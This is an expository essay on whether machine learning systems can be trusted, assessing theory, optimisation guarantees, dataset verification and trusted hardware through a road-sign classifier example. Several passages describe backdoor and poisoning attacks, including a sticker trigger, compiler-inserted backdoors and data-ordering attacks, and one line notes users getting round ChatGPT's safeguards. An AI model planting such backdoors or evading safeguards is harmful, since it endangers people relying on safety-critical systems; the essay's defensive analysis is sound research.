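# Trust factors for machine learning systems: theory, optimisation, data and hardware

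## The four conditions and the system they apply to

Machine learning builds software from examples instead of hand-written rules. Engineers choose a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and run a training procedure that adjusts the weights until the function gives good answers on the examples. The trained function is called a model. Anyone who relies on a model for something important would like a reason to think its answers are right. With ordinary software, the usual way to get one is to read the code line by line and ask what each line is for, but nobody can do that with a few million weights that no person chose.

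One response is to look at how the system came about. On this proposal a machine learning system is trustworthy, meaning that it deserves reliance for a stated use, when it meets four conditions, or trust factors:

1. Theory justifies the method. (Should this method work?)
2. The training procedure comes with optimisation guarantees. (Did training find what its designers wanted it to find?)
3. Someone has verified the dataset. (Is the data what its suppliers say it is?)
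4. The system runs on trusted hardware. (Did the machine compute what its operators told it to?)

One example of such a system is a camera in a car that recognises road signs. Software crops each sign out of the picture and shrinks it to 32 by 32 pixels, each with a red, green and blue value, which gives 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. A neural network then picks one of ten sign types. The builders train it on 19,829 photographs of German signs. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) uses a training set of this size and format, then adapts the trained models to a smaller Belgian set of 3,158 images.

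For the sign reader, theoretical justification might be a generalisation bound, which is a proved upper limit on the model's error on new pictures from the same source as its training or test pictures. It might also be a robustness certificate, a proof that the answer stays the same for every picture within a stated distance of a given one. Optimisation guarantees concern the training algorithm, usually a version of stochastic gradient descent. This algorithm repeatedly takes a small random batch of pictures, measures the error on them and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. A guarantee might be that the error gets within a stated distance of the lowest possible value after a given number of steps.

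Verifying the dataset means checking where the photographs came from, whether the labels are right and whether anyone has altered them. These checks are much weaker than proof. *SoK* (2021), a survey of machine learning governance, found no work that formally guaranteed that a dataset would deliver properties such as privacy, robustness or fairness. Trusted hardware usually means a chip with a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that shields code and data from the rest of the machine and from the machine's owner. Such a chip can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of which code or data it has loaded.

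A guarantee here is a statement that must hold whenever its listed assumptions hold. If an assumption fails, the car may misread the sign even though the mathematics is correct.

### Trust, trustworthiness and what would be enough

People can trust things that don't deserve it. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023), a philosophy paper, takes trusting an algorithm to mean treating its output as sufficient for belief. For example, a driver who trusts the sign reader sees "80" on the dashboard and believes that the limit is 80. The driver can do this even if the sign reader is terrible. Security researchers make a related distinction between trust and assurance, which *SoK* credits to Bishop. Trust is an often vague belief that a system is secure, while assurance is the techniques for building confidence from evidence that the system meets its requirements. Despite their name, the trust factors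 are meant to supply assurance. The term "trusted hardware" adds to the confusion, because engineers call a component trusted when the rest of the system depends on it, whether or not it is reliable.

The four conditions are probably not necessary for trustworthiness, at least on one respectable view. Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified when it comes from a reliable process, and *Machine Learning and Knowledge* applies this to models: if a model is 90% accurate over the relevant situations, 90% of the beliefs formed from its outputs are true. A sign reader that really was this accurate would deserve some reliance even if nobody could prove a theorem about it. The natural objection is that a track record covers only past situations, and people want grounds for expecting it to continue. That seems right, but it makes the four conditions evidence of trustworthiness rather than part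 of what the word means.

Anyone who calls a system trustworthy because it meets all four conditions is making a different claim, that the four together are sufficient. This is much stronger than saying that each one helps, and a single untrustworthy system that meets all four disproves it.

A proved property may not be the one anyone needed. Researchers usually define the robustness of a model f at an input x roughly as f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ within distance Δ of x. Namiot and Sneps-Sneppe, in *On Audit and Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, point out that this definition does not require f(x) to be correct. A sign reader that answers "stop" to every picture satisfies it for any Δ. Ruling out such a system requires a specification, a precise statement of what the system should do, and none of the four conditions provides one.

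### From photographs to an answer

The pipeline is the series of steps from raw data to a running model. *ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) maps it in some detail and marks 24 points where a defender could look for tampering and 24 where an attacker could insert a backdoor. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. A simpler version of the pipeline, with eight steps, is enough for the sign reader.

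The builders first collect photographs, discard the useless and badly labelled ones, split the rest into training and test sets, and preprocess them, for instance by rotating them or shifting their colours. A sampler then supplies the training photographs in batches, and the order matters. The average step of stochastic gradient descent points in the right direction if every batch is equally likely to be chosen. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) observe in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* that practitioners rarely test or enforce this condition. Light Blue Touchpaper, the blog of the Cambridge security group, gives the example of a lender who collects financial data representative of the whole population but starts training on ten rich men and ten poor women drawn from it. The resulting credit model could be biased even though every record is genuine.

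The architecture is the arrangement of layers and connections inside the network, and builders commonly copy it from public code. Bober-Irizar and colleagues note that even standard designs circulate in several versions, with small differences that change performance. A theorem about the published design therefore may not apply to a downloaded copy.

Machine learning systems use random numbers nearly everywhere, including to set starting weights, choose batches, and generate the noise on which some robustness certificates depend. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson, 2023) describes how these systems leave random number generation to the compiler, the cloud provider or another part of the toolchain. The certificates hold only if the noise follows a normal distribution, which few people check.

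After training, engineers often compress the weights by storing them with fewer digits. A compiler then translates the model, through several intermediate languages, into machine code for a particular chip. The chip runs that code on the camera's images.

| Step | In the sign reader | Trust factor that covers it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 19,829 labelled photographs | Verified dataset |
| Sampling order | The sequence of batches | None (an assumption behind the optimisation guarantees) |
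| Architecture | Layers and connections | Theoretical justification, for the design on paper only |
| Random numbers | Starting weights, batches, noise | None (an assumption behind both theory and optimisation guarantees) |
| Training | Adjusting the weights | Optimisation guarantees |
| Compilation | Translation into machine code | None (attestation can identify the compiled program, but not show that it matches the model) |
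| Chip | Running the program | Trusted hardware |
| Inputs in use | Pictures taken on the road | None (generalisation bounds assume the same source as the training or test pictures) |

Half of the rows have no trust factor of their own. The conditions could be extended a little. For example, if the builders also train inside a trusted execution environment, an attestation can record which sampler ran, though not whether it was a good one. But the gaps are significant. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) argued that safe use in safety-critical applications requires verifying the entire pipeline, and that the field was still far from being able to do so.

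### Trusting trust

The concern behind the compilation row is much older than modern machine learning. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described an attack on compilers in his 1984 Turing Award lecture, "Reflections on Trusting Trust". An attacker alters a compiler so that it adds a secret password whenever it compiles the login program. Anyone who reads the compiler's source code can spot this change, so the attacker also makes the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiles a new version of itself. The attacker then deletes both changes from the source code. Anyone who inspects the source will now find nothing wrong, but compiling it with the existing compiler still produces a corrupt compiler.

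Clifford and colleagues apply this argument to machine learning with ImpNet, a backdoor that a compiler inserts into the model. They argue that it is usually impossible to prove that machine code performs the same computation as the original algorithm. The sign reader's photographs, architecture and weights could all pass inspection even though the program in the car performs a different computation.

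A formally verified compiler exists for C, but Clifford and colleagues argue that its proofs were themselves machine-assisted, so the tools that check the compiler also need checking. Taken to its limit, this argument is too strong, because it implies that nobody should rely on any program. A more modest reading is that every check depends on something it doesn't cover, so people eventually have to accept some component on other grounds. They often choose trusted hardware, but a chip that correctly reports which program it has loaded doesn't show whether the compiler translated the source code faithfully.

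### Who might interfere

Whether a check is useful depends on what attackers are expected to do. A threat model is a statement of what an attacker can see and change, and what the attacker wants.

The simplest attacker of the sign reader is someone with a spray can. *Trustworthy AI*, a review article by the computer scientist Jeannette Wing, cites work in which graffiti on a stop sign made a classifier fail to recognise it as a stop sign. This attacker changes only the last input to the pipeline. Poisoning requires much earlier access, because the attacker changes the training data to alter what the model learns. For example, an attacker might add photographs of stop signs with a small yellow sticker, all labelled "speed limit 80", to plant a backdoor that the sticker triggers. Attackers can also plant backdoors without changing the data. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025),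 a survey, distinguishes data poisoning from backdoors in the weights and from manipulation of the architecture itself.

What the user does with a supplied model also matters. Bober-Irizar and colleagues consider a user who runs the model unchanged, one who adjusts its weights on new data (such as Belgian signs), and one who keeps only the architecture and retrains from scratch. Retraining from scratch discards any weights the supplier tampered with but keeps any tampering in the architecture.

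A threat model that considers only whether outsiders can edit the photographs is too narrow. Shumailov and colleagues list the operating system, the disk and the storage manager among the places from which an attacker could reorder training data without editing any of it. Dahiya and colleagues complain that current industry protocols trust the underlying software and hardware without any clear threat model. If they are right, these components are called trusted because someone decided not to examine them.

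### When nothing has gone wrong except the world

A system can also fail without an attacker. Trusted computing, the tradition behind the hardware condition, lets a machine run only approved software and protects that software from interference. In *On Trusted AI Platforms*, Namiot, Ilyushin and Pilipenko describe the resulting trust as confidence that an application works as it did when its developers tested it. They argue that this isn't enough for machine learning. The application can run exactly as intended and still give untrustworthy results because the data has changed.

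For example, suppose the sign reader is right 99% of the time on clean signs and 80% of the time on signs with snow on them. Its builders test it in summer and measure 99% accuracy. In January, three signs in ten have snow on them, and accuracy falls to 0.7 × 99% + 0.3 × 80% = 93.3%. Errors rise from 1 in 100 signs to nearly 7. The program has not changed, so an attestation of its code would still be valid.

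Namiot and Sneps-Sneppe accept that critical applications need trusted computing, since someone who alters the error calculation in a software framework could affect every model built with it. But they call this the smallest problem for machine learning, and say the main source of distrust is data processing.

### Where the list comes from, and its rivals

We found no text that states all four conditions together. They come from separate literatures on learning theory, mathematical optimisation, documenting and securing data, and trusted computing. The closest texts cover only parts of the list. In *On assessing trust in Artificial Intelligence systems*, Namiot and Ilyushin treat trust in an AI system as trust in its results, which they say requires, among other things, stability, the ability to generalise and the absence of backdoors. They add that almost none of the associated risks has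 a complete method of assessment.

The Cambridge group's demand is broader in one way. Light Blue Touchpaper's *ML models must also think about trusting trust* calls for assured provenance, a record of where each component came from and what people did to it, for the model, the tools that compile it, the training data and the order of the batches, or "in short, everything". That would fill several of the empty rows in the table. It leaves out theory, though, so a sign reader could have complete records and still be badly designed. A signature on the finished model can't replace these records. Clifford and colleagues point out that a signature shows only that the model came from someone with access to the key, and the user must then trust that person's whole supply chain as well.

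A presentation from Aleksander Madry's lab at MIT, which Namiot and Sneps-Sneppe quote, gives three rules in mock-biblical style. The first is not to train on data you don't trust, because it may be poisoned. The second is not to let anyone use your model or observe its outputs unless you trust them completely, because they might steal it or probe it for weaknesses. The third is not to fully trust your model's predictions, because of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to cause a wrong answer. Only the first rule matches one of the four conditions. The third is hard to reconcile with declaring a model trustworthy, since it applies however carefully the model was built.

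Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, approach trust through the promises developers make. They want developers to make verifiable claims, meaning falsifiable statements whose likelihood can be assessed using evidence and arguments. They group the ways of supporting these claims into institutions, software and hardware. The institutional measures, which include outside audits, rewards for people who find flaws, and the sharing of incident reports, have no counterpart among the trust factors. They draw a comparison with flying, where passengers trust an airline manufacturer because of the technologies, norms, laws and institutions around it, and its publicity campaigns contribute little. They also concede that some important claims cannot be verified at all.

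Wing's list in *Trustworthy AI* is longer. It starts with the properties people want from any computer system (reliability, safety, security, privacy, availability, usability) and adds others for AI, including accuracy, robustness, fairness, accountability and transparency. These properties describe the finished system, whereas the trust factors mostly describe how it was built and what it runs on. A sign reader could therefore meet all four conditions and still store the location of every car that uses it.

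Wing also proposes writing what a proof about a model should establish as D, M ⊨ P, where M is the model, P is the property, D is the data, including data the model has not yet seen, and ⊨ means "satisfies". For the sign reader, P might be that darkening a picture slightly never changes the answer, and D would have to describe the roads, cameras and weather for which this should hold. Including D in the formula makes the snow problem explicit, but whoever specifies the unseen data has to make assumptions about it, quite possibly the same ones that went into building the model. Wing suggests checking D separately with statistical tools, or starting with a specification simple enough for a person to inspect and refining it from there. She leaves open what to do about large real-world datasets that fit no common statistical model, which very likely include collections of road photographs.

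## Proofs about the trained model: what theoretical justification guarantees

Three kinds of theorem can justify relying on a trained model such as the sign reader: generalisation bounds, robustness certificates, and formal verification, which proves that a stated property holds for every input in some set. Each depends on assumptions that people usually have to check by observation rather than by more mathematics.

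### How often the model will be wrong

The simplest generalisation bound needs no theory of neural networks. The builders set aside n labelled pictures, train the model without them, and then measure the fraction of them it gets wrong, which is the observed error. The true error is the fraction it would get wrong over the entire source of pictures, and nobody can measure that error directly. The observed error could be lower than the true error if the n pictures happened to be easy.

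Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how likely this is. Suppose the observed error falls short of the true error by t or more. For any positive number s, the chance of this is at most e^(−st) multiplied by the average value of e^(s × shortfall). If the pictures are independent, that average splits into n factors, one per picture, and because the model is either right or wrong on each, no factor exceeds e^(s²/8n²). The chance is therefore at most e^(−st + s²/8n). Choosing s = 4nt makes this as small as possible, namely e^(−2nt²). Let δ be the risk of a misleading result that the builders will accept. Setting e^(−2nt²) equal to δ and solving for t shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

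true error ≤ observed error + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

If a model misclassifies 2% of 10,000 test pictures, the margin at 99% confidence is √(ln(100)/20,000), or about 0.0152, so the true error is at most about 3.5%. The formula doesn't include the number of weights, so the bound works equally well for networks of any size.

The guarantee requires the builders to choose the model before they look at the test pictures. If they try 1,000 models on the same pictures and keep the best, that model may have scored well by luck. They can allow for this by giving each model a thousandth of the acceptable risk, which replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(1,000/δ) and raises the margin from 1.5 to 2.4 percentage points.

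The same reasoning gives no useful guarantee when the builders have only training pictures. Training in effect searches through every possible setting of the weights, so the risk must be divided among all of them. A network with a million 16-bit weights has 2^16,000,000 settings, a number whose natural logarithm is about 11.1 million. With the sign reader's 19,829 training photographs, the margin is √(11.1 million / 39,658), or about 16.7. The theorem then guarantees only an error rate below roughly 1,670%, a bound researchers call vacuous. Reducing the margin to 10 percentage points would take about 555 million photographs.

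### Paying for the length of the description

The builders can also divide the risk unequally. Before seeing any data, they can fix a scheme for writing models as bit strings and give larger shares of the risk to models with shorter strings. If no model's string is the beginning of another's, a model that takes C bits can have a share of 2^(−C), and the shares add up to at most 1. The margin for that model becomes √((C ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n). A sign reader that compresses to 1,000 bits would have a margin of about 13 points, while one that needs all 16 million bits would again have a margin of 1,670%.

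This is a compression bound, one of a larger family called PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). For a PAC-Bayes bound, the builders fix any weighting of the possible models beforehand, and the margin grows the further training moves from it. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) reports that Dziugaite and Roy used the method in 2017 to obtain a meaningful bound for a three-layer network that reads handwritten digits.

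Useful error bounds are harder to prove for language models because these models have billions of weights. Some recent bounds are only slightly better than random guessing. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) measures error in bits, and a random guess from GPT-2 Small's vocabulary has an error of 15.62 bits. The model's measured error was 7.37 bits, and the proved bound was 14.84. With 32,000 calibration samples instead of 200,000, the bound rose to 20.11, which is worse than guessing. The bound for Gemma-2B, a larger model, was better, at 13.60 bits compared with 17.97 for a random guess.

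Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, obtained much stronger results for a model with 4 billion weights, Qwen3.5-4B. They studied training in which the model writes an answer, a program checks it, and the weights shift towards answers that pass. Their bound charges only for the change that this training makes to the base model. With m training problems and n sampled answers to each,

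true accuracy ≥ measured accuracy − (1 + 1/√n) √((C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2m),

where C is the length of the compressed change in bits. To keep C small, they first trained a large "teacher" update with no such limit, then trained a far smaller "student" update to imitate it, and finally rounded each of the student's numbers to one of five levels. The student was on average 14,796 times more compressible than the teacher and kept 84–97% of its accuracy. Across mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the proved accuracy at 95% confidence was 9–51% above the base model's and within 6–11% of the student's own.

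These are good bounds, but two things limit their use as assurance. First, compression bounds apply to the compressed model. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* notes that an earlier bound for the language model LLaMA2 covered a copy with 2-bit weights and might not hold for the original. Second, the bound of Zhu and colleagues includes no complexity penalty for the base model, which is valid only if its makers fixed it without using the training problems. The general-knowledge set includes MMLU, a widely published collection of exam questions, and the base model may well have seen some of them.

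A builder who only wants to know how good one model is should probably test it on held-out problems. With 10,000 of them, the margin at 95% confidence is about 1.2 percentage points, which is far tighter than any of these results and requires no compression. Compression bounds are more interesting as an explanation of why training on some examples produces success on others.

### When the pictures come from somewhere else

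All of these bounds assume that the new pictures come from the same source as the old ones. A change in the source is called distribution shift, and a change of country can be enough to cause it. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes a set of test networks that read road signs. One of them, trained on German signs, had an error of 3.55% on German test pictures. If there were 10,000 of these pictures, the held-out bound would put its true error below 5.1% with 99% confidence. On Belgian signs of the same types its error was 11.8%, and on Chinese signs it was 18.5%. Hoeffding's inequality still holds, but the bound it gives here covers only pictures from the German source.

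Deploying a system can also change the source of its data. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) give the example of a self-driving car that completes a million test miles safely. Once other drivers get used to such cars, they may drive more aggressively around them, so the test miles would no longer represent the conditions the car will face. They advise assuming that some shift will occur.

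An attacker produces the most extreme shift, because an attacker can choose the inputs. If a backdoor in the sign reader responds only to a yellow sticker, and no test picture has one, the held-out bound remains correct for ordinary pictures and is no help with the ones that matter. (Some backdoors are provably undetectable by any efficient test.)

### A certificate for one picture

Robustness certificates consider one picture at a time, so they avoid the question of where pictures come from. The most widely used method, randomised smoothing, replaces any classifier f with a smoothed classifier g. To classify a picture x, g adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, runs f on the result, and repeats this many times. It then returns the answer that f gave most often.

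Let pA be the probability that f gives the most common answer under noise, and pB the probability of the runner-up. A theorem by Cohen and colleagues shows that g gives the same answer for every picture within distance

R = σ/2 (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The idea is that moving the picture slightly also moves the cloud of noisy copies slightly. Most copies in the new cloud could have come from the old one, so f's answers can't change much. In the worst case, a flat boundary separates the copies that f calls "stop" from the rest, and the cloud moves straight towards it. A move of length r then reduces the probability of "stop" from pA to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ). This stays above one half as long as r is less than σ Φ⁻¹(pA), which is what the formula gives when pB = 1 − pA.

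Nobody knows pA exactly, so certification is a statistical procedure. Dahiya and colleagues describe the steps:

1. Run f on a small number of noisy copies and note the most common answer.
2. Run f on a much larger number of fresh copies and count how often that answer appears.
3. Use the count to calculate a lower limit on pA that holds with the chosen confidence.
4. Take pB to be 1 minus this limit, which can only make R smaller.
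5. Calculate R.

With σ = 0.25 and a lower limit of 0.99 on pA, the certified radius R is 0.25 × Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 0.25 × 2.326, or about 0.58. Certifying a radius of 4σ, which is 1.0 here, at 99.9% confidence takes about 100,000 noisy copies of a single picture, which is a lot of computation for a camera in a moving car.

Distance here means the square root of the sum of squared changes to the pixel values, which run from 0 to 1. The sign reader takes 3,072 of these values, so a radius of 0.58 covers a change of about 0.01 to all of them at once, or less than 3 brightness steps out of 255. A sticker that covers 5 × 5 pixels and changes each of their 75 values by 0.5 gives a distance of 4.3. The certificate therefore covers faint noise over the entire picture, but not large changes to part of it, such as stickers or spray paint.

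More noise doesn't necessarily increase the radius. Doubling σ to 0.5 would double the radius if pA stayed at 0.99, but noisier pictures are harder to classify, which can lower pA. If pA drops to 0.88, the radius is back to about 0.58.

The proof also assumes that the noise is truly random. Computers mostly use pseudo-random generators, which calculate each number from the previous one, so the assumption is strictly false. Engineers rely on the numbers being close enough to random, but someone who tampers with the generator can make the certified radius far too large. The certificate also covers only g, so it doesn't protect a car that saves time by running f once on the original picture.

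### Checking every input in a set

Formal verification aims to remove the small chance of error that randomised smoothing leaves. The user specifies a set of inputs and a condition on the outputs, and a program called a verifier either proves that the model's output meets the condition for every input in the set or finds a counterexample. For the sign reader, the set might contain every picture that differs from a certain photograph by at most one brightness step per pixel value, and the condition might be that the answer is "stop".

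Most verifiers work on networks built from a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative numbers with zero. A verifier can compute the range of values each neuron might take, layer by layer, but these ranges quickly become too wide. Suppose two neurons both output the same number, somewhere between 0 and 1, and the next neuron subtracts one output from the other. The result is always 0, but a verifier that tracks only ranges computes a range of −1 to 1. The best tools therefore track how neurons depend on their inputs. When that isn't enough, they split the problem into two cases, one where a ReLU's input is positive and one where it is negative. In the worst case, k ReLUs whose inputs could have either sign produce 2^k cases.

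Probably no verifier can always avoid this explosion, because a ReLU network can encode satisfiability, a logic puzzle that asks whether a set of clauses can all be true at once. Let inputs of 1 and 0 stand for true and false, and take the clause "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃". The expression ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃) is 1 when the clause is false and 0 when it is true. A network that starts at 1 and subtracts one such term per clause therefore outputs 1 only if every clause is true. A second output can detect fractional inputs by adding up ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) for each input, since this expression is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. Proving that no permitted input makes the first output 1 and the second 0 is then the same as proving that the puzzle has no solution. Every problem in the class NP reduces to satisfiability, so exact verification is NP-hard, and no known method solves all such problems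 quickly.

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show how well verifiers do on the networks people build. The annual verification competition gives some idea. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams and 25 benchmarks. In 2026, 13 tools competed on 30 benchmarks. The largest network was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million weights, and the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 properties set for that network. The tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. One benchmark consisted of 100 disguised logic puzzles with up to 100 variables, and four tools solved every one.

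The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify, though. The properties for VGG-16 start with changes to a single pixel. The road-sign networks are about a hundred times smaller, but the 45 problems for them were to determine whether the answer stays the same when every pixel value can change by up to a set limit, between 1 and 15 units. No tool proved robustness for any of the 45. The winning tool found counterexamples in 36, and the other 9 remained unsettled. Verification thus showed that a sign reader with 96% accuracy could easily be fooled.

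Training a network to be easier to verify lowers its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues report results for networks trained this way on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. One network was right on 83.5% of the original pictures and provably right on 66.0% under any change of up to 2/255 to each pixel value. For another network, with changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. Even with 1,000 seconds allowed per picture, verification ran out of time on about 5% of the 60,000 cases tested across six such networks.

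Verifiers can have bugs too. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong or unsupported verdict. The worst gave 955 such verdicts, which its author attributes partly to a last-minute bug, and the winner gave one. The organisers hope eventually to require any tool that declares a property true to supply a written proof that a separate program can check.

Rounding causes a subtler problem. Many verification algorithms treat a network's calculations as exact arithmetic on real numbers, but chips round their results, and the order of operations affects the rounding. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) come out slightly different. Such a difference can change which answer wins when two are nearly tied. The competition's organisers therefore fixed one version of the software that runs the networks, and they acknowledge that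 the verdict in borderline cases depends on the implementation. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds calls conclusions that treat floating-point numbers as real numbers completely irrelevant, which seems too strong. At least one competitor, PyRAT, accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor, and a proof with a comfortable margin will usually still hold despite small rounding errors.

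| Theorem | What it guarantees | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out bound | A limit on average error | New pictures come independently from the same source as the test pictures, and nobody used the test pictures to choose the model |
| Compression bound | A limit on average error | New pictures come from the same source as the training pictures, the builders fixed the encoding beforehand, and the system runs the compressed model |
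| Randomised smoothing | The same answer within distance R of one picture | The noise is random and normally distributed, and the system runs the smoothed classifier |
| Formal verification | A stated property for every input in a set | The specification is correct, the verifier has no relevant bug, and the chip's arithmetic matches the proof's |

### Robustly wrong

Even if every assumption in the last two rows holds, the sign reader may still be dangerous, because robustness doesn't require correct answers. If the sign reader takes a "50" sign for "80", a certificate with a radius of 0.58 proves that it will make the same mistake on every picture within that radius. A certificate also guarantees an error if its radius is large enough to include a picture with a different correct answer, because the sign reader will give both pictures the same answer.

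Namiot and Sneps-Sneppe report an argument by Christian Kästner, a software engineering researcher at Carnegie Mellon, that robustness alone can't show that software is safe, because safety is a property of the whole system around the model. A car that checks each sign against a map might be safe even if its sign reader is mediocre. Namiot and Sneps-Sneppe add that practitioners often use "robustness" to mean that a model performs as well in use as it did in development. They suspect that researchers study small changes mainly because these are easy to describe formally. In an automatic system, it hardly matters whether an alteration is invisible, because no human is looking at the picture.

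Engineers can specify better properties to prove when the inputs have clear meanings. ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions, has five inputs describing the state of the aircraft, so engineers can write down what the advice should be in a given situation. In the 2026 competition, the best tools proved 139 of its 186 properties and found counterexamples to the other 47. But nobody can write down which combinations of 3,072 pixel values show a stop sign, which is part of the reason for using machine learning to recognise one. Specifications for image classifiers therefore usually cover a photograph that a person has labelled and the images that differ from it only slightly.

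The specification gap is the difference between what people write down and what they mean. In another competition benchmark, safeNLP, one network detects when a user is asking a chatbot whether it is human. The benchmark's designers generate rewordings of a question, convert each into 30 numbers, and draw the smallest box that contains them all. The verifier then tries to prove that the network gives the right answer everywhere in the box. This property is precise, but a user may phrase the question in a way that falls outside the box, and much of the box may correspond to no sentence.

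### Proving safety against a model of the world

Dalrymple and colleagues propose proofs about a system's consequences instead, an approach they call "guaranteed safe AI". Wing, whose formula D, M ⊨ P makes the data explicit, is a co-author. The approach has three components: a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which describes the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which produces a proof, or a bound on the probability, that the system meets the specification in the world model. For the car, the world model would cover roads, weather, brakes and other drivers, and the specification might limit how often the car exceeds the speed limit by more than 10 km/h.

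They argue that this effort is needed because testing can't provide enough confidence for the most dangerous systems. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. Max Tegmark, a co-author, argues in *Provably Safe AI* that general AI without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, as selling untested drugs is.

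Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that formal verification is deduction about rules and symbols, and the world rarely fits into those. Engineers formally verified software aboard the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars, but by one estimate software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of a Mars mission, and the proof did not address the rest. Dickson also thinks that the most worrying threats are too complicated to model. In 2022 a leading simulation of a single minimal cell covered 20 minutes of its life, while predicting precisely what a new virus does to a person would mean simulating some 36 trillion cells for years. Even a perfect model would need data about its starting conditions that nobody can collect. Hatfield-Dodds objects more briefly that the world model only moves the problem, since someone then has to show that the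 model matches the world.

Nora Ammann, also one of the proposal's authors, answers these critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She accepts that every guarantee is relative to a model, but argues that the model needs to be accurate, not exact. If a model allows for any temperature below 50 degrees, and the real temperature always stays below 50, whatever follows from the model is true. To show that a virus can't infect people, one could check whether any of its proteins could get it into a human cell, without simulating a body. This test is cautious, so it would also reject some harmless viruses. She adds that a monitor can compare the model's predictions with events and switch control to a simpler backup system when they disagree. The proof then needs to cover only a short period and show only that the backup can still recover.

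The guarantee is conditional and the monitor checks the condition, so one commenter was wrong to argue that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless. Another commenter asked how anyone could make a cautious model of human psychology, which is much harder to answer. A model that allows people to do anything is certainly accurate, but very little can be proved safe in it. If the modeller rules out some behaviour to make the proof work, the proof depends on the unproven empirical claim that people never behave that way.

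Ammann largely concedes this, and her proposal is more modest and more plausible than proving AI safe. She doesn't think the approach suits chatbots or problems that depend on what particular individuals do, and recommends it for electrical grids, supply chains and other areas with solid science. For specifications, she suggests listing states the system must never enter, which is easier than describing everything people want, and she points out that outsiders can at least inspect an explicit list.

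### What cheaper proofs change

Much of this debate was about how much effort formal work takes. Ammann expected AI to reduce that effort greatly, and the 2026 competition suggests that she was right about verification. A small team at Stony Brook University had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, write the second-place tool, Vibecheck, over two months. It settled 3,108 problems in the main track, compared with 3,164 for the winner, which builds on a long series of research papers. Unlike the winner, Vibecheck gave no wrong verdicts.

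If proofs continue to take less work, several rows of the earlier tables will become easier to fill. Builders could verify the code around the model, or redo a proof with the chip's actual rounding rules. Who or what wrote the verifier would also matter less, provided that it produces proofs and a small trusted program checks them. Exact verification remains NP-hard, so some networks will probably be too hard for any tool to verify, but builders can avoid many of these by training networks that are easier to check.

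Making proofs easier to produce does much less to justify the remaining assumptions. Dickson accepted in 2024 that AI would help with proving theorems, but argued that the greatest difficulties come earlier, in modelling and specification. Ammann hopes that AI will help there too, for instance by finding surprising cases that a specification permits, while people check every change to the model. AI might well find that the sign reader's specification omits snow, but someone would still have to count how many signs have snow on them in winter.

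## Theorems and experiments about training: what optimisation guarantees

The proofs in the previous section start from a finished model, while optimisation guarantees concern the search for its weights. These guarantees can rule out only a failure to find weights that score well in training. A sign reader with the best possible training score can still perform badly on the road.

### What training minimises

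The loss is a number that measures how bad a model's answer is on one example. Builders usually use −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct label. A sign reader that gives "stop" a probability of 0.9 on a picture of a stop sign has a loss of 0.105. If it gives "stop" a probability of 0.1, the loss is 2.303. Builders can't train on a count of mistakes instead, because a tiny change to a weight usually changes no answers, so the count doesn't show which way to move the weight.

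Builders would like to minimise the risk, which is the average loss over the entire source of pictures. They can't measure it directly, so most methods use the empirical risk, the average loss over the training set, as a proxy, as Pfau and Jung (2024) explain in *Engineering Trustworthy AI*. The theorems below take the training set as given, so they concern the empirical risk. The generalisation bounds in the previous section address how well it approximates the risk.

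Let w be the list of all the weights, f₁(w), f₂(w), …, fₙ(w) the losses on the n training pictures, and f(w) their average. The gradient ∇f(w) lists the slope of f for each weight, and it points in the direction in which f rises fastest. Stochastic gradient descent repeats three steps:

1. Choose one picture i at random, each with probability 1/n.
2. Compute ∇fᵢ(w), the gradient of the loss on that picture alone.
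3. Replace w with w − γ∇fᵢ(w), where γ is a small number called the step size.

In practice the algorithm averages over a small batch of photographs. Either way, a step takes much less computation than one that uses all 19,829.

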